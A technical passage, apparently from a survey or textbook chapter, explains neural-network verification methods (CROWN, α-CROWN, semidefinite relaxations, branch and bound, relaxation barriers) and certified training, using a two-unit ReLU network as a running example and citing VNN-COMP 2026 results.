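CROWN sets the lower line's slope α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU for each unit separately, but doesn't account for what later layers do with the unit's output.

The two-unit network shows how this can go wrong. Here u and |l| are both 2, so the rule sets both slopes to 1. With a common slope α, the lower bound on the output is

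y ≥ α(x1 + x2) + α(x1 − x2) = 2α·x1 ≥ −2α.

The rule therefore proves only y ≥ −2, which is worse than the interval bound of 0. A slope of 1/2 gives a lower bound of −1, and a slope of 0 gives the true minimum, 0. The upper bound is 3 in every case because it doesn't use the lower lines.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, let gradient search choose the slopes. Let L(x, α) be the linear lower bound that the backward pass produces for a particular set of slopes. The search looks for

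the maximum over α of (the minimum over x in X of L(x, α)).

Researchers now call this method α-CROWN. On the two-unit network, a search that starts at α = 1/2 lowers α to 0, which improves the bound −2α from −1 to 0.

If the search over slopes stops too early, the bound is looser than necessary but still valid, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid line. Stopping a latent adversary's gradient search too early, by contrast, can make the network look safer than it is. The minimum over x needs no search because there is an exact formula for the minimum of a linear function on a box.

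α-CROWN can also adjust the slopes used to compute l and u for the hidden units. This shrinks the relaxations and improves the final bound at the same time. For that reason it sometimes beats a linear-programming solver, which finds the exact optimum but only for limits that somebody has fixed beforehand.

### How a dual solution certifies the bound

The triangle bound on the two-unit network can be written as a single line of algebra. With z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2,

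3 − y = (z1/2 + 1 − a1) + (z2/2 + 1 − a2) + (1 − x1).

Each bracket on the right is one of the relaxation's constraints, rearranged so that it is never negative for an allowed input. The left-hand side therefore can't be negative either, which means y ≤ 3. A reader can check this certificate without trusting the solver that found it, by expanding the brackets and confirming that the constraints are valid.

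A dual solution is a list of multipliers, one for each constraint. In this example they are all 1. Multipliers for inequality constraints must be zero or positive, because a negative one would reverse the inequality. Poorly chosen multipliers give a weaker bound but never a false one, a property called weak duality. Salman and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the best multipliers give a bound equal to the relaxation's optimum.

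The slopes in CROWN act as multipliers. The constraint a ≥ αz is α times the constraint a ≥ z plus (1 − α) times the constraint a ≥ 0, so choosing α sets the weight on each of the triangle's two lower sides. If l and u are fixed, the best slopes give the same answer as the linear program.

Wong and Kolter used this connection to avoid solving the linear program. They showed that its dual has the structure of a network run backwards, much like backpropagation, so a single backward pass produces a valid set of multipliers. They set each slope to u/(u − l) without optimising it, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper line. On the two-unit network this gives α = 1/2 and the lower bound y ≥ −1, which is valid but not the best available.

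A complete certificate must also include a justification for l and u, because the triangles depend on them. Each limit is a bound on part of the network and has its own multipliers to check.

### Semidefinite relaxations

The triangle relaxation handles each ReLU separately. Once it has fixed the input, the value it allows for a1 has no effect on the values it allows for a2. To connect the units, Raghunathan and colleagues include products of variables in the relaxation. They begin with an exact description of the ReLU:

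a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a(a − z) = 0.

The last condition forces a to equal either 0 or z, and the first two ensure that it equals the larger. The input limits become x1² ≤ 1 and x2² ≤ 1. All the conditions are now linear or quadratic, but the quadratic equation makes the problem non-convex.

The relaxation introduces a new variable for each product, such as a1·a2 or x1·a1, and arranges these variables in a matrix P. Let v be the list (1, x1, x2, a1, a2). If the new variables equaled the products they stand for, P would equal vvᵀ, the table of products of every pair of entries of v, including each entry with itself. Requiring P = vvᵀ would make the problem non-convex again, so Raghunathan and colleagues require only that P be positive semidefinite. This means that expanding the square of any weighted sum of the entries of v, and taking the value of each product from P, never gives a negative result.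 Every true table of products satisfies this condition, so the relaxation is sound. Some matrices that don't come from any actual input also satisfy it, so the bound may be loose.

Raghunathan and colleagues use the same two hidden units to illustrate the advantage over the linear program. For inputs between −1 and 1, the semidefinite bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This is enough to prove y ≤ 2.5, and the dual again supplies a certificate that can be checked by hand:

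2.5 − y = (1 − x1²) + ½(1 − x2²) + (x1 − y/2)² + (1 − y/2)² + ½(a1 − a2 − x2)².

The two sides are equal whenever both units satisfy a(a − z) = 0. The input limits make the first two terms non-negative, and the other three are squares or half-squares, so they are non-negative too. This proof is a small example of the sum-of-squares proofs that Christiano had in mind, and it avoids splitting the network into four cases.

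| Method | Upper bound on y | y ≤ 3.5 | y ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | unknown | unknown |
| Triangles or CROWN | 3 | proved | unknown |
| Semidefinite relaxation | about 2.41 | proved | proved |
| True maximum | 2 | true | true |

The gap between the linear and semidefinite bounds can widen in larger networks. Raghunathan and colleagues analysed a network with d inputs, m hidden units and random weights of 1 or −1, whose output is the sum of the hidden activations. The linear program's bound is at least md/2. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m = d, the semidefinite bound is smaller by a factor that grows like √d.

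The linear program and the semidefinite relaxation were also compared on 1,000 handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1. On a four-layer network trained against attacks, the linear program certified none of the images and the semidefinite relaxation certified 82%. An attack succeeded on 9%, so the network's true worst-case error on these images is between 9% and 18%. The comparison slightly understates what the linear program can do, because both methods used interval limits for the hidden units, and tighter limits would have improved its results.

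That can't be the whole explanation, because the linear program also failed to certify 97% of the images on a network with a single hidden layer, where interval limits are exact. This network came from Raghunathan and colleagues' earlier paper, which bounded its error at 35%. The new relaxation lowered the bound to 20% without any change to the network. On a typical image, about 75% of the network's hidden units were unstable, compared with 20% in a network trained to suit the linear program. On that network, the linear program did almost as well as the new relaxation, leaving 22% of images uncertified rather than 20%.

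The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image, five times as long as the linear program. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, would require much larger programs, and Raghunathan and colleagues said that the solvers available in 2018 could not handle them.

### Why the proof holds, and what it leaves out

These methods are sound because every real run of the network on an input from the input set satisfies all the constraints in the relaxation. The inputs to the first ReLUs lie between the computed limits l and u. Each ReLU's output then lies in the convex region that replaced it, since that region contains the ReLU's whole graph between l and u. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the output. An upper bound that holds for everything satisfying the constraints therefore also holds for the network's real output. Li and colleagues state this as a theorem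 for the backward pass, assuming valid linear bounds for every operation.

The argument fails if any of the limits is too narrow. Suppose we estimated l and u by sampling a few inputs to the two-unit network and got −0.8 and 0.8 for both units. The triangle calculation would then give y ≤ x1 + 0.8 ≤ 1.8, which is false. Limits taken from observed activations may be good estimates, but they cannot support a proof.

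Computer arithmetic can cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. The mathematics assumes exact real numbers, but computers round, so a computed upper bound could fall slightly below the true maximum. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) lists soundness under floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that computers use, as a separate feature of its verifier, DeepZ. A verifier can ensure this by rounding every upper limit up and every lower limit down.

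A certificate also applies only to inputs in the input set. The two-unit network satisfies y ≤ 2.5 for all inputs between −1 and 1, but x = (1.3, 0) gives y = 2.6. Raghunathan and colleagues mention attacks that make clearly visible but inconspicuous changes to images, and large changes to text that keep its meaning. Such changes produce inputs outside the usual small neighbourhoods, and at the time nobody had a good mathematical definition of them.

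A proof also does not show that the specification was the right one. Wong and Kolter point out that a classifier may provably give the same label to every image in a neighbourhood and still be wrong about all of them. Proofs about controllers for physical systems can have a similar limitation. Li and colleagues verify a controller together with a model of the system it controls, and that model may itself be a neural network trained on data. The certificate covers the modelled system, so even with a valid proof, the controller could fail if the real system behaves differently.

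## When the bound is too loose: splitting cases, joint relaxations and proved limits

The triangle relaxation proves only y ≤ 3 for the two-unit network, so the verifier returns "unknown" for the specification y ≤ 2.5. If a stronger attack finds no counterexample either, the verifier needs a tighter bound. It can get one by splitting the problem into cases or by using a relaxation that keeps more of the relations between units.

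### Splitting on the sign of a unit's input

Branch and bound splits a verification problem into cases and bounds each one separately. In a ReLU network, it usually splits on an unstable neuron. The neuron is off for every input in one case and on for every input in the other, so neither case needs a triangle relaxation for that neuron.

For the two-unit network, the verifier can start with the sign of x1 + x2, the number going into the first unit.

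| Case | Output y | Upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | a2 | 2 | closed |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | x1 + x2 + a2 | 3 | split on x1 − x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | closed |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 | closed |

In the second row, the verifier still uses the triangle bound on a2, a2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. This gives y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which reaches 3 at x = (1, 1), so the verifier has to split again. The three closed cases cover the whole square, which proves y ≤ 2.5. The exact proof by hand took four cases, but branch and bound needs only three because, once the first unit is off, the bound is tight enough without splitting on the second.

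If a case fixes every unstable neuron, the network is linear within that case, and a linear program finds its exact maximum. Either that maximum satisfies the specification, or the program returns a real input that violates it. For the false specification y ≤ 1.9, the last case in the table would yield an input such as (1, 0), where y = 2. Branch and bound is complete because there are finitely many cases.

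Bounds within a case can also use the condition that defines it. Suppose the verifier wants a lower bound on y when x1 + x2 ≥ 0. Since a2 is never negative, y ≥ x1 + x2. Over the whole square that expression can fall to −2, but only at an input outside this case. For any β of at least 0, β(x1 + x2) is non-negative in this case, so subtracting it leaves a valid lower bound:

y ≥ (1 − β)(x1 + x2).

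Setting β = 1 gives y ≥ 0, which matches the true minimum. This multiplier is the β in α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines optimised slopes with branch and bound. Like the slopes, β can be tuned by gradient search.

A verifier can also split the input set. Cutting the range of x1 into the intervals from −1 to 0, from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 gives triangle bounds of about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, which again proves y ≤ 2.5. Splitting on the units gives a bound of exactly 2, but no finite number of input boxes would prove y ≤ 2, because the box containing the corner (1, −1) always leaves the first unit unstable and the bound slightly above 2. Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs, but halving one pixel's range in an image usually changes the bound very little.

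According to Baader and colleagues, early complete verifiers relied on general-purpose solvers, which limited them to small networks. Rudy Bunel and colleagues then presented branch and bound as a general framework in which fast incomplete methods bound each case. Most of the strongest verifiers now use this approach.

### Why the number of cases can explode

Each split turns one case into two, so a network with k unstable neurons may need up to 2^k cases. A proof can need a huge number of cases even when the answer is obvious to a person. Suppose someone adds up the outputs of 100 copies of the two-unit network, each with its own two inputs. The true maximum is 200, which a person would find by bounding one copy and multiplying by 100. The triangle bound is 300. To prove that the total is at most 250, the verifier must fully resolve at least 50 copies in every case, because a resolved copy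 contributes 2 to the bound and an unresolved one contributes 3. Resolving a copy takes three cases, so the proof needs at least 3^50 cases, or about 7 × 10^23, regardless of the order of the splits.

A cleverer method would handle this particular network easily, but there is probably no method that is both complete and fast on every ReLU network. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the verification problem is NP-complete, as Salman and colleagues note. Strictly, this result applies to the search for a counterexample. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Proving that no counterexample exists is coNP-hard, the equivalent for proofs of absence. A complete verifier that always finished in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) would show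 that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that turns 3-SAT, a classic hard problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true. Each clause can be tested by a single unit, such as ReLU(r − p − q), which equals 1 when "p or q or not r" is false and 0 when it is true. The output is 1 minus the sum of the clause units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

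An input could still be 0.5, which is neither true nor false. To rule this out, two more units per variable compute ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1), which is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between. A second output adds up these values, and the specification counts an input as a counterexample only if the sum is at most 0. A counterexample then exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The construction needs only one hidden layer, so verification is hard even for shallow networks.

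NP-completeness concerns the worst case over all networks, and many individual problems are much easier. Four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of these formulas, which had up to 100 variables. Difficulty also depends on how a network was trained. Salman and colleagues report that one exact verifier was fast on networks trained with Wong and Kolter's relaxation and much slower on normally trained ones.

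### The single-neuron barrier

A tighter bound lets the verifier close cases earlier, so it matters how tight a relaxation can be if it treats each neuron separately. The fast methods solve such relaxations approximately, and it seemed possible that solving them exactly would remove most of the looseness.

Salman and colleagues tested this in experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years. They computed the best possible bound of this kind for ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, some normally and some for robustness. One measure was the smallest change per pixel that would alter an image's label. A successful attack gives an upper limit on this number, and a verifier gives a lower limit. The upper limit was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the lower one. Solving the relaxation exactly raised the lower limit only slightly above the one from Wong and Kolter's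 quick method.

Some of that gap could come from a weak attack. But Salman and colleagues also estimated the share of images on which an attacker could succeed, comparing the relaxation's figure with one from attacks or an exact verifier. Solving the relaxation exactly did not significantly close this second gap either.

They also proved that, for ReLU and most other common activation functions, a verifier can't get a better bound by skipping the relaxation and taking the dual of the original non-convex problem. The best bound is the same either way. They called this limit a convex relaxation barrier.

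### Keeping inputs and units together

The triangle for a1 depends only on the total x1 + x2, and not on how the two inputs make it up. In 2020 Christian Tjandraatmadja and colleagues answered the barrier result with tighter inequalities that consider a unit's inputs individually. On the two-unit network, two inequalities of this type are

a1 ≤ 1 + x2

a2 ≤ 1 − x2.

The first holds because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. The second holds for the same reason, with x2's sign reversed. Adding them gives y ≤ 2, the exact answer, without any splitting. Applying them to all 100 copies at once proves that the total is at most 200. But a unit with many inputs can have exponentially many inequalities like these, so a verifier has to select the useful ones.

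A multi-neuron relaxation instead constrains the outputs of several units jointly. For the two-unit network, it adds the inequality a1 + a2 ≤ 2, which cannot be derived from separate constraints on a1 and a2. The resulting bound is again exactly 2.

The joint relaxation succeeds here because a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. The output of a network with one hidden layer is linear in its hidden activations, so taking the convex hull of all those activations jointly gives the exact bound. The computation required rises steeply with the number of units, so practical methods usually group only a few at a time.

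The bound also depends on which variables are grouped. In their paper on multi-neuron relaxations, Mao and colleagues use the network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), which computes the maximum of two inputs between 0 and 1. Its only ReLU is unstable, so a method that groups unstable neurons with one another has nothing to group, and it uses the triangle relaxation, which gives an upper bound of 1.5. A relaxation that also relates the ReLU to x2 includes the inequality ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which gives the correct bound of 1.

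### Limits that no convex relaxation of this kind escapes

Baader and colleagues proved that every finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers has some box of inputs on which the triangle relaxation gives loose bounds. Switching to a different network that computes the same function therefore cannot make the relaxation exact on every box. This is surprising because the true range is easy to find. The maximum never falls when either number rises, so it is enough to evaluate it at the corner where both numbers are smallest and the corner where both are largest.

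Baader and colleagues' proof starts with a small box on the line x1 = x2 in which every ReLU either switches exactly on the line or doesn't switch at all. Such a box exists because a finite network changes its behaviour along only finitely many boundaries. They simplify the network inside the box, without loosening its triangle bounds, until only x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) remains. That network has the loose bound of 1.5 when the inputs range from 0 to 1.

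The theorem concerns only exact bounds. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result on nearly exact bounds, which covers every continuous function on a closed, bounded region. For any error ε, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within ε of the function's true range on every box. Such a network might be enormous, though, and training is not guaranteed to find it.

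Joint relaxations can represent the maximum exactly, but Mao and colleagues showed that they also fail on some networks. They considered the strongest possible layerwise relaxation, which takes the convex hull of each layer's behaviour with all its units together. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and computes

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

f = |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|.

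Another layer of ReLUs computes the absolute values, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t).

If u1 and u2 are both positive, their sum is −2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1. Then f = 2 − u1 − u2, which is at least 1. If u2 is zero, f = |u1 − 1| + 1, which is also at least 1, and the same holds if u1 is zero. The true minimum of f is therefore 1.

But some inputs produce the activations (2, 0) and others produce (0, 2), so any convex set containing both points must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where f = 0. The relaxed lower bound is therefore at most 0. Later layers can't tighten this bound, because a layerwise relaxation never uses them to remove points from the set computed for an earlier layer. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

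Relaxing several adjacent layers together helps with this network. But for any fixed number of layers, Mao and colleagues can build a network on which the method fails, by inserting layers that copy their inputs unchanged. The inserted layers separate the two halves of the network, so no group of layers covers both. Even a relaxation that always covers 99% of the layers fails on some network. Only a relaxation that covers every layer at once is always exact, and computing it amounts to solving the original problem. The result extends to other activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh. Mao and colleagues have formalised their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

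Their argument covers relaxations built from linear constraints. The semidefinite relaxation uses a different kind of constraint, but it isn't exact either, since it gives a bound of about 2.41 on the two-unit network. The hardness result makes it unlikely that anyone will find an efficient relaxation that is always exact.

Mao and colleagues give two ways around the limit. One is to rewrite the network without changing the function it computes. In the example, f is never below 1 on real inputs, so adding a final step that computes 1 + ReLU(f − 1) leaves the output unchanged but raises the relaxed lower bound to 1. This is useless for verification because it requires knowing the true minimum in advance, but it shows that every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some network that a layerwise joint relaxation bounds exactly. Baader and colleagues' theorem rules out the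 same result for the triangle relaxation.

The other way is to split the input set into convex pieces that stay convex as they pass through each layer. The example needs only three pieces to prove f ≥ 1: one where u2 is off, one where u2 is on and u1 is off, and one where both are on. The enclosure doesn't contain (1, 1) in any of them. In the worst case, a joint relaxation needs no more pieces than a single-neuron one to reach exact bounds, and in one of their examples it needs exponentially fewer than DeepPoly. But a joint relaxation takes longer to bound each piece, so the proof may not be faster even with fewer pieces.

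### What verifiers could solve in 2026

The annual competition is the best available evidence of how far these methods go in practice. α,β-CROWN won in 2025 and again in July 2026. In the 2026 main track, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, by finding 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. That share is inflated by 1,080 problems involving tiny text classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 units. Without them, it was 91%.

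Ladner and colleagues let each team choose among modest cloud machines of equal cost, and the winning team chose one with a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Time limits varied by benchmark, from 20 seconds per problem for the text classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest network.

The results for SuperSimple, an entry that never splits cases, suggest how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. It also ran without a graphics card, so some of the difference may be due to speed.

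| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Verifiers have improved greatly on the collision-avoidance networks, which each have five inputs and 300 hidden units. Verification originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools solved every problem within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

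A network's parameter count does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition, with 150,528 inputs, but some of its specifications allowed changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers were about 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN solved only 62% of the problems in their benchmark. Transformers, the networks used in modern language models, contain operations that are harder to enclose tightly than ReLU. The benchmark's designers had also removed problems that were easy to prove or refute.

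A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. There is reason for caution, because the organisers marked ten of its answers on other benchmarks incorrect. Ladner and colleagues also warn that the transformer benchmark may not expose an unsound verifier, because its designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples.

The winner also did poorly on image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, solving 38 of 60 problems. The designer chose these problems to cover a range of difficulty, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve within 1,000 seconds. Across all 60,000 test problems for the same networks, α,β-CROWN had timed out on only 5%. Even so, the allowed changes were tiny, at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel.

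### When rounding changes the answer

Rounding in computer arithmetic can affect counterexamples as well as bounds. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate the specification on one machine and satisfy it on another, because the outputs differed. They scored the results twice, once requiring an exact violation and once accepting counterexamples that came within one millionth of one.

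The more lenient rule accepted more counterexamples and so counted more proofs as wrong. Incorrect answers rose from 2 to 20 for a tool called CORA and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT. They rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, but that tool estimates the output range by searching for extreme values, and its developer acknowledges that its claims of proof are unsound.

A checker that allows a numerical tolerance may mark a correct answer wrong. The two-unit network satisfies y ≤ 2, but if the checker counts any output above 1.999999 as a violation, it will accept the input (1, 0), which gives y = 2, as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the specification and another refute it, and both would be correct under the rules.

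Ladner and colleagues changed the rules in 2026 to prevent this. A counterexample's input must now lie within the input set, with no tolerance. The organisers run that input through a fixed version of the same software, and the counterexample counts as a full refutation only if the output violates the specification exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers can't use the counterexample to penalise another tool's proof. They describe this as a compromise, because their reference software also rounds.

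The new rule makes counterexamples more reliable but does little to check proofs. Tools don't yet have to submit a certificate when they report a property as proved, so the organisers usually learn of a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. This matters more as verifiers become more complicated. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months using the AI coding agent Claude Code. The organisers marked none of its answers incorrect, which is encouraging but, like any test result, doesn't prove that the tool is correct.

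For branch and bound, a certificate would list the cases, show that they cover the input set, and give the multipliers that prove the bound in each case. The certificate for the two-unit network would have three short entries, but one for a hard problem could have millions. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal. Until such proofs are required, anyone relying on a verifier should check how it handles rounding, and would be wise to ask for a slightly stronger bound than they need.

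## Training a network so that it can be verified

Certified training changes the network to lower a proven upper bound on its worst-case loss, so that the trained network is easier to verify. Splitting cases and tightening relaxations leave the network unchanged.

A version of the two-unit network with one adjustable weight, w, shows how this can work:

a1 = ReLU(x1 + w·x2)

a2 = ReLU(x1 − w·x2)

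y = a1 + a2.

The true maximum of y is 2 for every w from 0 to 1. The interval bound is 2 + 2w, because interval arithmetic bounds each unit by 1 + w. Gradient descent on that bound reduces w. At w = 0.25 the bound is 2.5, which proves y ≤ 2.5 without splitting into cases, whereas the original network, with w = 1, needed three.

The output now depends less on x2. At x = (0, 1), the output falls from 1 to 0.25. If the task requires the network to respond to x2, training has made the proof possible but reduced accuracy. The triangle bound is 2 + w, so training with the triangle relaxation could have stopped at w = 0.5 and kept more of the response to x2.

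### The procedure, and where each loss sits

For a classifier, let dᵢ be the score of wrong label i minus the score of the right label. The usual training loss for one image is

log(1 + sum over wrong labels i of exp(dᵢ)),

which rises whenever any dᵢ rises. If a relaxation proves that dᵢ is at most Dᵢ throughout the input set, replacing each dᵢ with Dᵢ gives a relaxed loss that is at least as large as the true worst case. Certified training then repeats four steps.

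1. Take a batch of training images and an input set of some radius around each.
2. Propagate bounds through the network to obtain every Dᵢ.
3. Compute the relaxed loss and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss, and enlarge the radius a little.

The radius starts near zero and grows slowly, which keeps training stable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, recount that interval training originally needed hundreds of passes through the data for this phase. Over the same period, the loss shifted from κ = 1 to κ = 0 in

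κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × relaxed loss.

Later work shortened the training schedule by using better starting weights and an extra penalty term. A low relaxed loss on the training images proves nothing about other images, so researchers still run a verifier on each test image after training.

Three losses always come in the same order:

loss under the attack found ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ relaxed loss.

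Adversarial training lowers the loss that an attack finds, but the true worst-case loss can still be high. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which therefore cannot exceed that bound. If y is the loss, the original two-unit network has a true worst-case loss of 2, and a successful attack reaches it. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3, and the interval relaxation gives 4.

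The loss that a latent adversary finds has no fixed place in this order. Around the activations (0, 0), the loss at radius 0.5 is 1, which is below the attack's loss of 2. At radius 3 it is 6, which is above both relaxed bounds. Developers cannot tell from the latent loss alone whether it is below the attack's loss or above the relaxed bounds.

### What certification costs in accuracy

Researchers mainly report standard accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly, and certified accuracy, the share for which a verifier also proves that the label stays correct throughout the input set. They usually test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The radius is the largest change allowed to each pixel, as a fraction of the brightness range.

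| Benchmark and radius | Training | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial | 88.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | certified | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 78.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | certified | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | adversarial | 47.2% | 17.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | certified | 41.9% | 28.4% |

The adversarial rows come from De Palma's *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). De Palma gave the verifier up to ten minutes per image and tried only the first 500 test images. For TinyImageNet, those 500 are somewhat easier than average. De Palma's own certifiably trained network reached 32.6% on them, against about 28% on the whole test set. The certified row for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 comes from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* by Melis,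 Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026). The other two certified rows describe networks that Ladner and colleagues used in the 2026 verification competition.

A network with certified accuracy near zero can still withstand strong attacks on most inputs. At 2/255, a standard set of strong attacks failed on 73% of test images for De Palma's adversarially trained network, though most of those images have neither a known counterexample nor a proof of robustness.

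The table covers ReLU networks. SortNet, an architecture that limits how fast its output can change as the input changes, does better at a radius of 8/255, with 40.4% certified and 54.8% standard accuracy. On a version of ImageNet with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's method averaged 14.1% certified and 28.6% standard accuracy at a radius of 1/255.

Certified accuracy has improved more at small perturbation radii than at large ones. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, plain interval training with modern tuning certifies 56% of images, ten points below the current best. At 8/255 it certifies 35.3%, and later methods for ReLU networks have added about half a point, along with five points of standard accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues suspected that published comparisons exaggerate the gains, because each method has settings that trade standard accuracy against certified accuracy and most papers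 report a single choice. They searched each method's settings automatically and compared the full range of trade-offs. They found that many earlier results were poorly tuned and that recent advances were smaller than reported, especially at larger radii.

### Why loose bounds train better

Training with a tighter relaxation often gives worse results than training with a looser one, although the tighter one should demand less sacrifice for the same proof. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on handwritten digits with several relaxations and measured certified accuracy at a radius of 0.3. Intervals gave 86.8%, CROWN 70.2%, and Wong and Kolter's parallel-line relaxation 69.8%, even though intervals certify the least on an ordinarily trained network.

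They also proved that a strictly tighter relaxation, with its best possible weights, must do at least as well as a looser one, because it certifies everything the looser one does on any given network. Yet a hybrid that is strictly tighter than intervals reached only 83.7%, so the problem must be that gradient descent fails to find the good weights.

Jovanović and colleagues point to two properties of the loss, continuity and sensitivity. CROWN's rule for choosing the lower slope shows how continuity can fail. For the original two-unit network, the rule proves only y ≥ −2. Subtracting a billionth from each unit's input makes u slightly smaller than |l|, so the rule switches both slopes from 1 to 0 and the bound jumps to 0. A gradient computed before the jump does not reflect it. Sensitivity is how non-linearly the loss responds to the weights. When it is high, the gradient is a poor guide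 beyond a very short step. Interval bounds are continuous and much less sensitive. Attempts to repair one property of a tighter relaxation often damaged another.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the harm with a single unit, y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x ranges from −1 to 1 and training tries to minimise CROWN's lower bound on y. For w between 0 and 1, that bound equals w, so gradient descent moves w towards 0. At 0 the bound jumps to 1, and it stays there for every smaller w. If a step takes w to 0 or below, training gets stuck because the gradient there is zero.

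To fix this, they replace the loss at the current weights with its average over many slightly perturbed copies of the weights. Averaging turns a jump in the loss into a slope, and they prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and differentiable. The table gives certified accuracy from one of their comparisons, using the faster of their two smoothing methods.

| Relaxation used in training | Ordinary gradient | Smoothed loss |
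|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 91.2% | 90.5% |
| CROWN with interval limits for hidden units | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| CROWN | 90.0% | 91.9% |

With smoothing, the tighter relaxations outperform intervals. Interval training does slightly worse with smoothing than without it, so smoothing doesn't improve every kind of training. This is good evidence for the explanation based on continuity and sensitivity, because smoothing changed only the shape of the loss and not the relaxations. The practical gain is small, with smoothed CROWN beating ordinary interval training by less than one percentage point. The amount of noise also has to be chosen carefully, because too little leaves the jumps in place and too much flattens the loss completely.

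The best results for ReLU networks in 2026 still rely on intervals. Baader and colleagues argue from their expressivity results that tighter relaxations would make more networks available to training if the optimisation problems could be overcome. But single-neuron relaxations have their own limits, and Mao and colleagues suggest designing training methods for multi-neuron relaxations.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

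Most leading methods now aim between the two ends of the ordering. The simplest is MTL-IBP, which minimises

(1 − α) × loss under attack + α × interval loss.

At α = 0 this loss gives adversarial training, and at α = 1 it gives pure interval training. The useful values of α are often tiny. Melis and colleagues tried a closely related loss on TinyImageNet with α between 0.0005 and 0.05. As they lowered α, standard accuracy rose steadily, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

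Another method, SABR, runs an attack and then computes interval bounds over a small box around the point it finds. Suppose the attack on the original two-unit network finds (1, 0), and the box has a half-width of 0.1. The box must stay inside the input set, so its centre moves to (0.9, 0). Each unit can then reach at most 1.1, so the estimate is 2.2, much closer to the true maximum of 2 than the interval bound of 4 over the full input set. But if the attack stops at (−0.8, 0), both units are off throughout the box and the estimate is 0. Because the estimate can fall below the true worst case, it can guide training but can't certify the result.

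The newest variants add a teacher, an adversarially trained network whose behaviour the new network learns to copy. De Palma compares the two networks' internal activations, while Melis and colleagues compare their output probabilities when the new network is under attack. With the same teacher and verifier for both methods, copying probabilities gave 3.5 points more certified accuracy on average and 1.7 points less standard accuracy than copying activations. These modest differences may partly reflect tuning.

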